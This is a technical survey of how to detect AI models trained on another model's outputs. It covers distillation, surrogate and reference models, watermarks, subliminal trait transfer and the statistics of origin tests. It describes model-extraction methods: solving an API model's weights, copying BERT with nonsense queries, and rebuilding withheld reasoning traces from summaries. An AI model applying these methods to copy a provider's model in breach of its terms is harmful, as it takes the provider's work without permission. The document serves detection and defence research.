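# Detecting Models Trained on Another Model's Outputs

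## Surrogate models, reference models and the question of origin

Companies that build large AI models mostly sell access to them and keep the models private. Customers send questions through an interface and receive replies computed on the company's servers. A rival can collect enough of these replies to train its own model to respond in the same way. The company cannot rule this out without closing the service, so researchers have looked for ways to tell whether a finished model learned from another one.

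Suppose a provider sells answers to questions about tax law, and six months later a rival releases a model that gives similar answers, with the points in the same order, the same pet phrases and a few of the same mistakes. The rival may have trained on the provider's answers. It may instead have slightly altered a leaked copy of the provider's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Or both companies may have used the same public texts and arrived at similar models separately. The provider has to choose between these explanations before it closes accounts or goes to court. Such disputes have already arisen. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training on answers from its model Claude, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*,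 reported a similar charge against one of them, Moonshot, that September.

### How one model learns from another

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Training happens in stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes those used for a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. This produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen questions and answers. DeepSeek began with thousands of these examples, each with the reasoning written out. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that earned a reward, for instance for a correct final answer in mathematics. R1 went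 through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice each.

Another model's outputs can enter training as pages in the pretraining text, as answers in fine-tuning, or as grades for the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. But a model can also improve sharply during a stage that uses no other model's outputs. DeepSeek trained a sister model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model and rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A rival's sudden progress is therefore weak evidence that it learned from someone else's model.

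Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Buciluă and colleagues introduced the idea and Hinton and colleagues popularised it, as a way to pack a large model's ability into a smaller one. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, write the quantity that the training minimises as a weighted sum over examples:

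$$\sum_{(x,y)} (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{hard}}(g(x),\,y) \;+\; \lambda\,\ell_{\text{soft}}(g(x),\,f(x))$$

Here *g* is the student, *f* is the teacher, *x* is an input and *y* is its true answer. The first term penalises the student for departing from the true answer, and the second penalises it for departing from the teacher's output. The student ignores the teacher when λ is 0 and only imitates it, including its mistakes, when λ is 1. For a blurred photograph of a cat, a teacher might put 70% on "cat" and 25% on "dog". A student that learns to reproduce those percentages also learns that the photograph looks somewhat like a dog, which the label "cat" alone would not show.

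Customers of a commercial language model usually receive only text, without probabilities, which makes distillation simpler. In its common form, described in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), someone sends the teacher a list of prompts, stores its answers, and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. Security researchers call this model extraction when someone without the weights does it through an interface. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) distinguishes extraction from model modification, in which someone who has the weights fine-tunes them or prunes them (removes those that matter least).

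Distillation is common practice. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and published them, and Anthropic calls the technique legitimate and widely used. Anthropic objects that the three laboratories broke its terms and its regional access rules. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement gives customers ownership of the output but forbids them to develop competing models with it, outside a defined exception. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban, and its *Business terms* also prohibit model extraction by name. Two developers could train identical models on the same answers, one with permission and the other without. A test of the model can therefore show at most that the training took place, and an investigator would have to consult the documents to determine whether it broke an agreement.

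### Surrogates and reference models

The source model is the one whose owner suspects copying, and the suspect model is the one whose origin is in question. Lukas and colleagues, who worked on image classifiers, define the set of surrogates of a source model *M* recursively:

$$\mathcal{S}_M \leftarrow \{\,\text{distill}(S, D) \mid S \in \mathcal{S}_M \cup \{M\}\,\}$$

The set includes any model distilled from *M*, with any dataset *D*, and any model distilled from a member of the set, however long the chain. The definition counts fine-tuning, pruning and retraining on the source's labels as forms of distillation. For example, suppose a laboratory trains a model on the provider's answers and publishes the weights, a hospital fine-tunes those weights on medical text, and a start-up trains its own model on the hospital model's replies. The start-up's model is a surrogate of *M*, even though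 the start-up never had an account with the provider.

A reference model performs the same task as the source, but its developer trained it without access to the source or any of its surrogates. *Stemma* (2026), a method for testing pairs of language models, draws a similar distinction. It treats two models as related if they are identical or linked by derivation, even under different deployment settings. It treats all other pairs as unrelated, however similar their architecture, training or performance.

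All of these definitions concern a model's history, but an investigator usually has only the trained model to examine. There is some reason to expect that history to leave a trace in the model. Lukas and colleagues point out that training pushes a reference model towards the true labels and a surrogate towards the source model's labels, which are not always correct. Where the source is wrong, a surrogate will tend to make the same error.

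Two models can also produce similar outputs because they were trained on similar text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, with an existing measure of how often two models produce matching tokens on the same prompts. Two fine-tuned copies of Pythia-1.4B scored 0.82 and 0.77 against the original. A model trained separately on a deduplicated version of the same text scored 0.80, so no cut-off on this measure classifies all three correctly. Models from other families scored between 0.49 and 0.65, which suggests that the measure reflects shared training text as well as shared descent.

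Comparing weights can also lead to the opposite error, missing a model that was trained on another's outputs. A student that began from its own starting weights inherits none of the teacher's, so a search for copied weights may find nothing, however closely the student imitates the teacher.

### Three questions about origin

People who accuse a developer of copying a model often conflate three questions that require different evidence: whether the developer copied the source model's weights, whether it trained the suspect model on the source model's outputs, and, if so, which outputs it used.

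A model can start from one developer's weights and then be trained on another developer's outputs. Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A test for copied weights should trace the student to Meta's model, while a test for distillation should trace it to OpenAI's. Someone who ran only the weight comparison would wrongly conclude that the student had no tie to OpenAI.

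Researchers ask either whether a model was trained on a particular teacher's outputs or which teacher from a list of candidates produced its training data. Shi and colleagues prefer the second question for most of their experiments because it needs no absolute threshold. The method scores every candidate and picks the highest, so it will name a teacher even if the true one is missing from the list or there was none.

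Rawat and colleagues distinguish their problem from that of identifying which outputs a model was trained on, where the aim is to recover the prompts that produced those outputs. A provider may need to identify the outputs too, because its contract binds its customers, and a developer who found the answers in a public dataset may never have been a customer. Even a perfect match with stored answers might not show how the developer obtained them. OpenAI warns customers in its agreement that output may not be unique and that others may receive similar content. Records of who sent the queries help, but they show who collected the answers, and that person may never have trained a model on them.

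### Why independence comes in degrees

By definition, a reference model has had no access to the source or its surrogates. This condition is hard to meet for language models trained on recent web text, because people post chatbot answers on forums and blogs, where web crawlers collect them. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a statement in which DeepSeek says it pretrained its base model on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company's researchers also deny that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so the denial rests on its word.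 Its admission about the web pages is easier to believe, because the same would be true of almost any developer that trains on the web.

Read strictly, the recursive definition sets no minimum for how much of the source's output a model must have trained on. A base model trained on a few thousand ChatGPT answers among trillions of tokens would count as a surrogate of OpenAI's model, and so would every model later derived from it. The term would then cover much of the field and be no use in settling disputes. In practice, "independent" has to mean something weaker, roughly that the developer made no deliberate or concentrated use of the source's outputs, and an accuser has to show that the model trained on more than the background amount of them.

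Rawat and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they needed students and teachers with no shared past. They chose model families from different American organisations because they reasoned that legal constraints limit distillation between companies there, but conceded that earlier distillation was harder to rule out for the Chinese Qwen models. They also found it unreliable to judge a suspect in isolation, so their method measures what changed between the suspect and a baseline checkpoint, which is an earlier version or close relative, such as Llama 3.1 for a test of Llama 3.2. Chatbot text from the web that both versions were trained on affects both sides of the comparison. Rawat and colleagues call this checkpoint a "reference model", but Lukas and colleagues use that term for a model unrelated to the source.

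### Access, likelihoods and error rates

An investigator's access to a model determines what they can compute. White-box access means having the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is openly published. Black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs, like a customer of a chat service. Some tests need a level in between, where the investigator can also get the probabilities the model assigns to text, which some interfaces return. Papers draw the line between these levels differently. For example, Rawat and colleagues call their method black-box although it needs those probabilities.

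A customer can sometimes reach the middle level by querying the model repeatedly. Kuditipudi and colleagues had the open model OLMo-7B continue each of many text fragments sixteen times, and estimated the probability of the expected token by counting how often it came up. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true probabilities.

Investigators often have unequal access to the two models. Shi and colleagues assume that the investigator has the student's weights but can only query the teacher. *Stemma* assumes that the investigator knows the source model's scores for each next token but sees only the suspect's written replies, as a provider would when examining a rival's chatbot.

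The log-likelihood of a text under a model is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens makes texts of different lengths comparable. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the two tokens of a reply, the average is about −1.04. With probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, the average falls to about −3.45, which means the model predicted the reply much less well.

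Membership inference uses a model's log-likelihoods to test whether a text was in its training data, since models tend to predict texts they trained on better than comparable texts they did not. A provider might take a hundred replies that it sold to a suspicious account and a hundred fresh replies to similar questions, and check whether the suspect model assigns higher log-likelihoods to the sold replies. The fresh replies provide a baseline, which is needed because some text is easy for any model to predict.

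A fingerprint is an identifying trait that an investigator reads from an unmodified source model, whereas a watermark is a secret signal that the owner plants beforehand in the model or its outputs. The fingerprint of Lukas and colleagues is a set of slightly altered images, "conferrable adversarial examples", chosen so that surrogates repeat the source's wrong labels more often than reference models do. A watermark could be a faint, secret preference for certain words in all the model's writing. An owner who prepared nothing before release can use only fingerprints. Usage varies here too. Kuditipudi and colleagues apply "fingerprinting" to methods that plant a hidden trigger in a model, which are watermarks in the sense used by Lukas and colleagues.

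A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the innocent explanation that the evidence may discredit. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe a dispute between Alice, who trained a model, and Bob, who may be using a derivative of it. Their null hypothesis is that Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Alice put her training examples in random order. If Bob's model is independent of her training run, that order should fit his model no better than any other shuffle. If it fits better than 999 random shuffles, the p-value is one in a thousand.

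That figure is not the probability that Bob is innocent, and it limits the risk of falsely accusing him only if the test uses the right null hypothesis. Kuditipudi and colleagues calculated that when a test uses models from other families as its standard of independence, two separately trained Pythia models get a p-value of about 0.00001, so the test wrongly flags one as a copy of the other.

Many tests have no exact p-value and need a cut-off. Investigators set it by running the test on models of known history, often shadow models that they train for the purpose. The true positive rate is the share of derived models that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of independent models that it flags. A test that flags 18 of 20 derived surrogates and 1 of 20 independent reference models has rates of 90% and 5%. A stricter cut-off generally lowers both. The ROC curve plots one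 rate against the other over all cut-offs. The area under it (AUC) is 1.0 if some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if the test does no better than chance. Small samples can make a test look better than it is. A test that flags a quarter of all independent models still has about a 6% chance of flagging none in a sample of ten.

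## What a model trained on another's outputs takes from it

A test of origin can detect only what the surrogate took from the source model. Security researchers have measured this since at least 2016, mostly to find out how cheaply a customer could copy a model sold through an interface. Their experiments also show how closely, and in what ways, the copies resemble the source.

### Solving for the weights of a simple model

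Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services from companies such as Amazon and Google that let customers train a model and query it for predictions. The simplest model on offer was logistic regression, which turns a list of *d* numbers *x* into the probability of a "yes":

$$f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+\beta),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

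The owner keeps the weights *w* and the constant *β* secret. But anyone can undo the function σ, because the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), equals *w*·*x* + *β*. Each reply therefore gives a linear equation in the unknowns, and *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to find *w* and *β*.

For example, suppose a lender's model has two inputs. A customer submits (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives the probabilities 0.269, 0.731 and 0.119, whose log-odds are −1, 1 and −2. The first log-odds value is *β* = −1, and subtracting it from the other two gives *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −1. The customer can now compute the lender's answer for any applicant without paying for it.

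Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy such models, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform. They also used 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, and the copy matched the original on more than 99.9% of the inputs they tried. Returning only labels, without probabilities, made extraction up to 100 times slower but did not stop it.

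A copy of a logistic regression has the same weights as the source, but matching weights would be weak evidence of copying. With the usual penalty on large weights, the training problem has a single best solution, so two companies that trained separately on the same data with the same settings would get the same weights.

### Copying the right answers and copying the mistakes

Nobody can solve a large network this way, so a copier has to train a new model on the source's replies. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two measures of success in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. They are accuracy, the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly, and fidelity, the share on which it gives the same label as the source, right or wrong. If the source labels a photograph of a wolf as a husky, a copy that also answers "husky" scores higher on fidelity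 but lower on accuracy than one that answers "wolf". An investigator needs to measure fidelity, since any two competent models share most of their correct answers.

Jagielski and colleagues extracted an image classifier that its developer had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They had it label 1.3 million public photographs and trained a new network on those labels. On a lenient measure that considers a model's top five guesses, the copy agreed with the source on 96.2% of test images. The same network trained on the public dataset's own labels agreed on 95.1%. Copying raised agreement by only about one percentage point, so overall agreement on ordinary images would hardly separate a surrogate from a reference model.

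Randomness in training also limits fidelity. Another experiment, on small pictures of clothing, repeated an extraction ten times, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. Agreement on test images was 93.4%. Fixing both raised it only to 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce tiny random differences. Agreement on images of random pixels was between 59% and 66%. A surrogate will therefore repeat some of the source's mistakes and miss others, so a test has to look for an excess of shared errors.

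### Language models copied with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, applied extraction to BERT, an early language model from Google that developers adapted to particular tasks. They trained copies on the source's replies to random strings of words. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the source scored 93.1% and the copy 90.1%, for about $62 in query fees. On SQuAD, a test in which the model picks the answer to a question out of a passage, the source scored 90.6 and the copy 79.1. With real Wikipedia passages and scrambled questions, the copy reached 86.1. (These SQuAD scores are F1, which measures word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100.)

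The copies learned the task from the source's replies, but some of their ability came from the public version of BERT they started from, which had already learned a good deal of English. Including probabilities in the replies made little difference. A film-review copy trained on labels alone scored 91.3%, compared with 91.4% for one that also had the probabilities.

Krishna and colleagues also trained five SQuAD models on the same data with different random seeds and measured how often their answers matched. Set beside the agreement between copy and source, the numbers are useful for detection:

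| Questions | Separately trained models | Copy and its source |
|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 90.4 | 86.6 (Wikipedia copy), 78.1 (random-word copy) |
| Wikipedia passages with scrambled questions | 53.0 | 59.2 (Wikipedia copy) |
| Random words | 41.2 | 50.5 (random-word copy) |

On nonsense questions, the copies resembled the source more than separately trained models resembled one another, but on real questions they resembled it less. All the models are trained towards the right answer to a real question. Nonsense questions have no right answer, so the reply depends on accidents of one model's training, which a copy can pick up only from the source. The comparison covers only one task, and each copy was tested on the same kind of nonsense it had trained on. A copy trained on ordinary questions might show a smaller difference.

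### What about a thousand examples teach a student

A label gives a student only the teacher's choice, while a full answer from a current language model also gives it the teacher's wording, layout and order of points. A reasoning trace adds the steps that led to the answer. To measure what small students gain from such material, Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small models separately on about 1,000 examples from each of three teachers. They did this with two sets of prompts, producing 24 students. The table gives scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for one of the two prompt sets. The Llama teacher supplied answers without traces, and the other two supplied both.

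| Student | Before | Llama-3.3-70B as teacher | Qwen3-8B as teacher | GPT-OSS-120B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.0 | 36.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.8 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.0 | 48.0 | dropped | dropped |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.6 | 27.4 | 28.1 | 29.4 |

Rawat and colleagues dropped five of the 24 students for failing to improve on both MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. By elimination, four of these were Llama students taught by Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, and the fifth was a Gemma student taught by Llama. Averages over the other 19 would therefore overstate the benefit.

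Some of the gains are also small enough to be chance. The smallest in the table, 1.4 points, is seven problems out of 500. Others may have little to do with the particular teacher. The Gemma student, which had no earlier training in answering questions, rose from 38% to between 49% and 53% on GSM8K with every teacher, so it may mostly have learned how to set out a solution. The larger Qwen student's rise of nearly 14 points with GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher is harder to explain in either of these ways.

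Traces seem to matter a great deal for mathematics. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares students trained on a teacher's full traces with students trained only on its final answers. On GSM8K, a Qwen2.5-1.5B student scored 74.9% with traces and 6.1% without, and a Llama-3.2-3B student scored 57.7% and 5.2%. These gaps probably overstate the benefit of the traces. Rawat and colleagues measured 67.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B before any distillation, so training on final answers alone seems to have made the student worse, presumably by teaching it to skip the working.

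A teacher can also grade a student's attempts or supply transcripts of its own work as an agent, including the commands it issued and the results it got back. Neither study measured the gains from grades or transcripts. A student can imitate the text of a transcript, much as it can with a trace. A grade conveys the teacher's judgement but none of its wording, so a student trained only on grades might improve without picking up the teacher's style, and a test for style would probably miss it.

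### When the provider withholds the traces

Many providers now show customers only an answer and a short summary of the reasoning, but this has not fully prevented others from benefiting from the reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) used a helper model to write plausible traces from the answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, then trained student models on the result. A Llama-3.1-8B student scored 52.4% on MATH500, compared with 13.0% after training on the answers alone and 16.4% after training on answers with summaries. A Qwen2.5-7B student scored 76.0% with the helper's traces, 68.4% with answers alone and 19.8% with answers and summaries.

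Part of this gain came from the helper, which in these runs had learned from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a model about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini. Training the Llama student on R1's own traces brought it to 59.6%, higher than the rebuilt traces did. When the helper learned from a much weaker model's traces instead, the Qwen student scored 73.2% after training on the rebuilt traces and 63.2% after training on the weaker model's own. But Qwen had scored 71.2% before any of this training, so the rebuilt traces raised its score by two points. The method seems most useful to someone whose best available model is much weaker than the source.

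Rebuilt traces also make the origin harder to establish. The helper wrote most of the student's training text, so the student may sound like the helper even though the answers came from GPT-5.4 mini.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students can also acquire traits that the training text does not appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a teacher instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student showed the same preference for owls.

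Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that share the teacher's starting weights. A simplified version, for a student that minimises the squared gap to the teacher's outputs, shows the idea. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix that says how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about *J*Δ. One training step of size η changes the student's weights by δ:

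$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge 0$$

The second expression measures how far the student's step moves it in the teacher's direction. It is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, whatever the training inputs are about. If the outputs reflect any of the teacher's change, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's.

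The guarantee needs shared starting weights because without them, training on the same outputs can push a trait in either direction. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how. Its preference for owls equals *a*, and the numbers it writes increase with *a* + *b*. Raising *a* creates the teacher and also raises its numbers. When a student with the same structure is trained to match those numbers, gradient descent raises both weights, so its preference for owls rises too. In a second student, the preference still equals *a* but the numbers increase with *b* − *a*. Training it to match the same numbers raises *b* and lowers *a*, so its preference for owls falls.

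The theorem covers one small step. It does not guarantee that later steps keep the same direction, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave the classifier three extra outputs that stood for no digit, and trained the student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. The training steps pointed towards digit recognition 78% of the time, though only very slightly. When they removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%.

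In language models the effect is less dependable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%, but only when the addition was a suitable size and the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) was the same in training and testing. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also report that it is typically absent under full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes that the effect needs LoRA, based on experiments that implant the trait by directly altering the teacher's internal activity.

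Researchers agree more widely that the effect weakens between model families. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to favour an animal shifts a model's internal activity in roughly one direction, and that the student learns this direction from the numbers. They extracted such directions from a Qwen model and an OLMo model and tested whether each helped predict numbers written under the same preference. The directions helped with numbers from the model they came from, but OLMo's made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. Each model represents "owl" in its own way, and the traces it leaves in a list of numbers have the same meaning only for a model built on the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within a response destroys these traces.

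Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to help a company with private weights detect copying, because a rival would normally have to start from other weights. It matters more when the student and teacher descend from the same open model, because an investigator could then find a shared trait even though nothing in the training data mentions it.

### What survives distillation

Students easily pick up a teacher's style. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, 32 examples were enough for a test to identify the teacher, and the test also worked on Llama students that had improved little from training on GPT-OSS-120B's outputs. A student can evidently adopt a teacher's style without gaining its ability, so a lack of improvement does not rule out such training. Students can also inherit preferences for particular tokens. Those trained on outputs from OpenAI's o1 picked up its frequent use of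 unusual Unicode characters. Wording can spread even through unrelated data when teacher and student share their starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained students only on numbers that a teacher had produced while counting shapes in pictures. When the students later explained their choices between images, they used more of that teacher's words and phrases than students of a control teacher did.

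Shared errors pass less completely, as the ceiling on fidelity shows, and they stand out best on inputs where separately trained models disagree.

A student trained on a large network's outputs does not acquire that network's weights. Jagielski and colleagues explain why the outputs cannot even determine them. In a common type of network, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out leaves every output unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a layer. Countless sets of weights therefore produce identical outputs, and training on those outputs does not steer a student toward the source's set.

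## What a statistical test of origin can establish

A test of origin compares two models and produces a score, such as how often their answers match or how well the suspect model predicts the source model's replies. The score is evidence only if the investigator knows what scores innocent models get. That requires defining "innocent", which researchers have done in different ways.

### What each null hypothesis covers

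*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of two models. The null hypothesis is that the models started from independent random weights. Rejecting it shows that the models are related through their weights, but not which came first, since both might descend from a common ancestor. The paper still counts a model distilled from another model's outputs as independent if it started from its own random weights.

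*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures how often the suspect's next token matches the source's on the same prompts, and how often it matches those of control models, which are assumed to be unrelated. The null hypothesis is that the suspect matches the source no more often than it matches the closest control. Rejecting it shows that the suspect and source are unusually similar, but does not establish why. For example, two independently developed models for medical diagnosis may give very similar answers because they do the same specialised job.

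A provider that watermarks its text can test a narrower hypothesis. In *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a secret key influences the teacher's choice of words, and the null hypothesis is that the suspect's text contains no information about that key. A model that never learned from the watermarked text could match the key only by luck. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore comes closest to showing that the provider's text reached the suspect's training, which is what the provider wants to know. The text may still have arrived indirectly, through a public dataset or another company's model.

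### Calibrating a score

Ideally, one would measure a test's false positive rate by retraining the suspect model many times without the source's outputs and counting how often the test flags the result. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model, because they do not know its training data and could not afford the retraining. They discuss writers who want to prove that a developer used their work, but a provider trying to prove that a suspect was trained on its model's outputs has the same problem.

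Testing the suspect model on other text, such as fresh replies it cannot have seen, does not reliably measure the false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues give an example. Suppose that, through accidents of training, half of all innocent models predict a certain text well, while every innocent model predicts the comparison texts poorly. A test that flags a model for predicting a text well would wrongly flag half of the innocent models, yet the comparison texts would suggest a false positive rate of zero.

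A model can also learn text without training on its original source. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still predict the name "Harry Potter" better than an invented alternative, because many web pages discuss the character. Similarly, a model could learn a provider's answers from web pages where customers quote them.

**Published models as controls.** Nikolić and colleagues avoid retraining by comparing against published models. Their controls were all the pretrained models in their two collections, 10 in one and 57 in the other, and 90–95% of the derivations their test reported were real. But their p-value accounts only for chance in which prompts were drawn. If the proposed source is just as unrelated to the suspect as ten controls are, it will still be the closest of the eleven one time in eleven, or 9% of the time, and with enough prompts even a small lead becomes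 statistically significant. Adding controls reduces that 9%, but adding prompts does not. Rawat and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing candidate teachers. With about 200 prompts, one candidate's negligible lead could be statistically significant even if the model had learned from none of them, so they require the lead to exceed a threshold set using models whose history is known.

The controls must also resemble the source as closely as an independent model might, or the test can wrongly flag independent models, as it did with the two Pythia models. Finding suitable controls may be getting harder, because capable models increasingly make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some of the answers may have leaked into their training data.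 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors, even after allowing for developer, architecture and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Controls that are older or weaker than the source are therefore likely to set the threshold too low, causing the test to flag too many capable models that are independent of the source.

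An investigator can instead train the comparison models, which are called shadow models. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) fine-tuned 50 copies of a small model on a teacher's reasoning traces and another 50 on reference answers. They then ranked each suspect's score among the scores of the second group. The investigator knows what data each shadow model was fine-tuned on, and anything in the shared base model affects both groups.

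The ranking is fair only if the developer of an innocent suspect would have trained it the same way the investigator trained the innocent shadows. A suspect trained on reasoning traces from some third model would fit neither group, and the ranking would not limit the risk of falsely accusing its developer. Chen and Du also assume that the suspect trained on the questions used in the test. A provider could ensure this only if it had identified the right customer's queries in its logs. To test a large commercial model, the investigator would have to train dozens of large shadows.

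**Exact randomisation.** The owner can avoid both kinds of comparison by using a random choice that it made before the suspect existed. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion possible numbers, and a model that never saw the article has no reason to prefer the one that the site picked. If the owner picks *x* at random from a set 𝒳 and flags any model that ranks *x* among its *k* most probable options, then

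$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

For any model not trained on the article, however its developer trained it, the probability that the article's number is among the ten the model rates most likely is at most ten in a billion. The number must also carry no meaning, because people might repeat a meaningful one elsewhere, as they do with Harry Potter's name, and a model could then learn it from another source.

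Several tests of origin use this idea. Kuditipudi and colleagues rely on the random order of the source's training examples. Zhu and colleagues use the order of neurons within a layer, which results from the random starting weights. Chang and colleagues rely on the random choice of the watermark key.

### The rank test

Chang and colleagues compute a score *S* for how well the suspect's text fits the provider's true key *k*\*, and do the same for *M* decoy keys, which they draw in the same way but never use to watermark the text that customers receive. The p-value is the share of all the keys, including the true one, that fit at least as well as the true one:

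$$p=\frac{1+\#\{j : S(k_j)\ge S(k^*)\}}{M+1}$$

Suppose there are 999 decoys and two of them score at least as high as the true key. Then *p* = (1 + 2)/1000 = 3/1000. If the suspect is innocent, the true key is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it will finish in the top three by luck three times in a thousand. The formula treats a decoy that ties with the true key as if it had scored higher, which raises *p* and weakens the case against the suspect.

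If no decoy does as well as the true key, *p* = 1/1000. This is the smallest value possible with this many decoys, however strong the resemblance, and adding decoys lowers that minimum. Chen and Du use the same formula with their innocent shadow models, so with 50 of them *p* cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. Generating another decoy key is usually much easier than training another shadow model.

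The guarantee applies on average over all the keys the provider might have drawn, but a provider draws one key and may use it against many suspects. Chang and colleagues tried 1,000 keys on the output of 43 models that had never trained on the watermarked text, each at three randomness settings. At a cut-off of 5%, the median key wrongly flagged 4.3% of these cases, but the worst key flagged between 23% and 26%, depending on the version of the watermark. If all keys had the same error rate, the worst would rarely exceed 13.5% by chance. A provider should therefore test its own key on unrelated models before it accuses anyone. It must also commit to the key in advance, because a dishonest accuser could otherwise search for one that flags the suspect.

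### From a p-value to an accusation

Even an accurate false positive rate does not tell a provider how many of its accusations will be correct. That also depends on how many of the suspects are guilty. Take an invented example in which a provider screens 1,000 models, of which 10 derive from its own, with a test that catches 80% of derived models. On average it will find 8 of the 10 and also flag some of the 990 independent models:

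| False positive rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1.0 | 89% |

At the conventional 5% level, about six out of seven accusations would be false. In general, if a fraction π of the suspects are derived, and the test has true positive rate *T* and false positive rate *F*, then

$$\text{share correct}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

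In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that researchers should judge membership inference by its true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1% or less. Most earlier methods did poorly by that standard.

The table overstates how well the strictest test would perform, because a stricter cut-off usually misses more derived models. For the version of the watermark that was hardest to detect, Chang and colleagues caught 80% of student models at a 5% false positive rate but only 45% at 0.1%. If the last row used the 45% detection rate, the provider would make 4.5 correct accusations for each false one, so 82% of its accusations would be correct.

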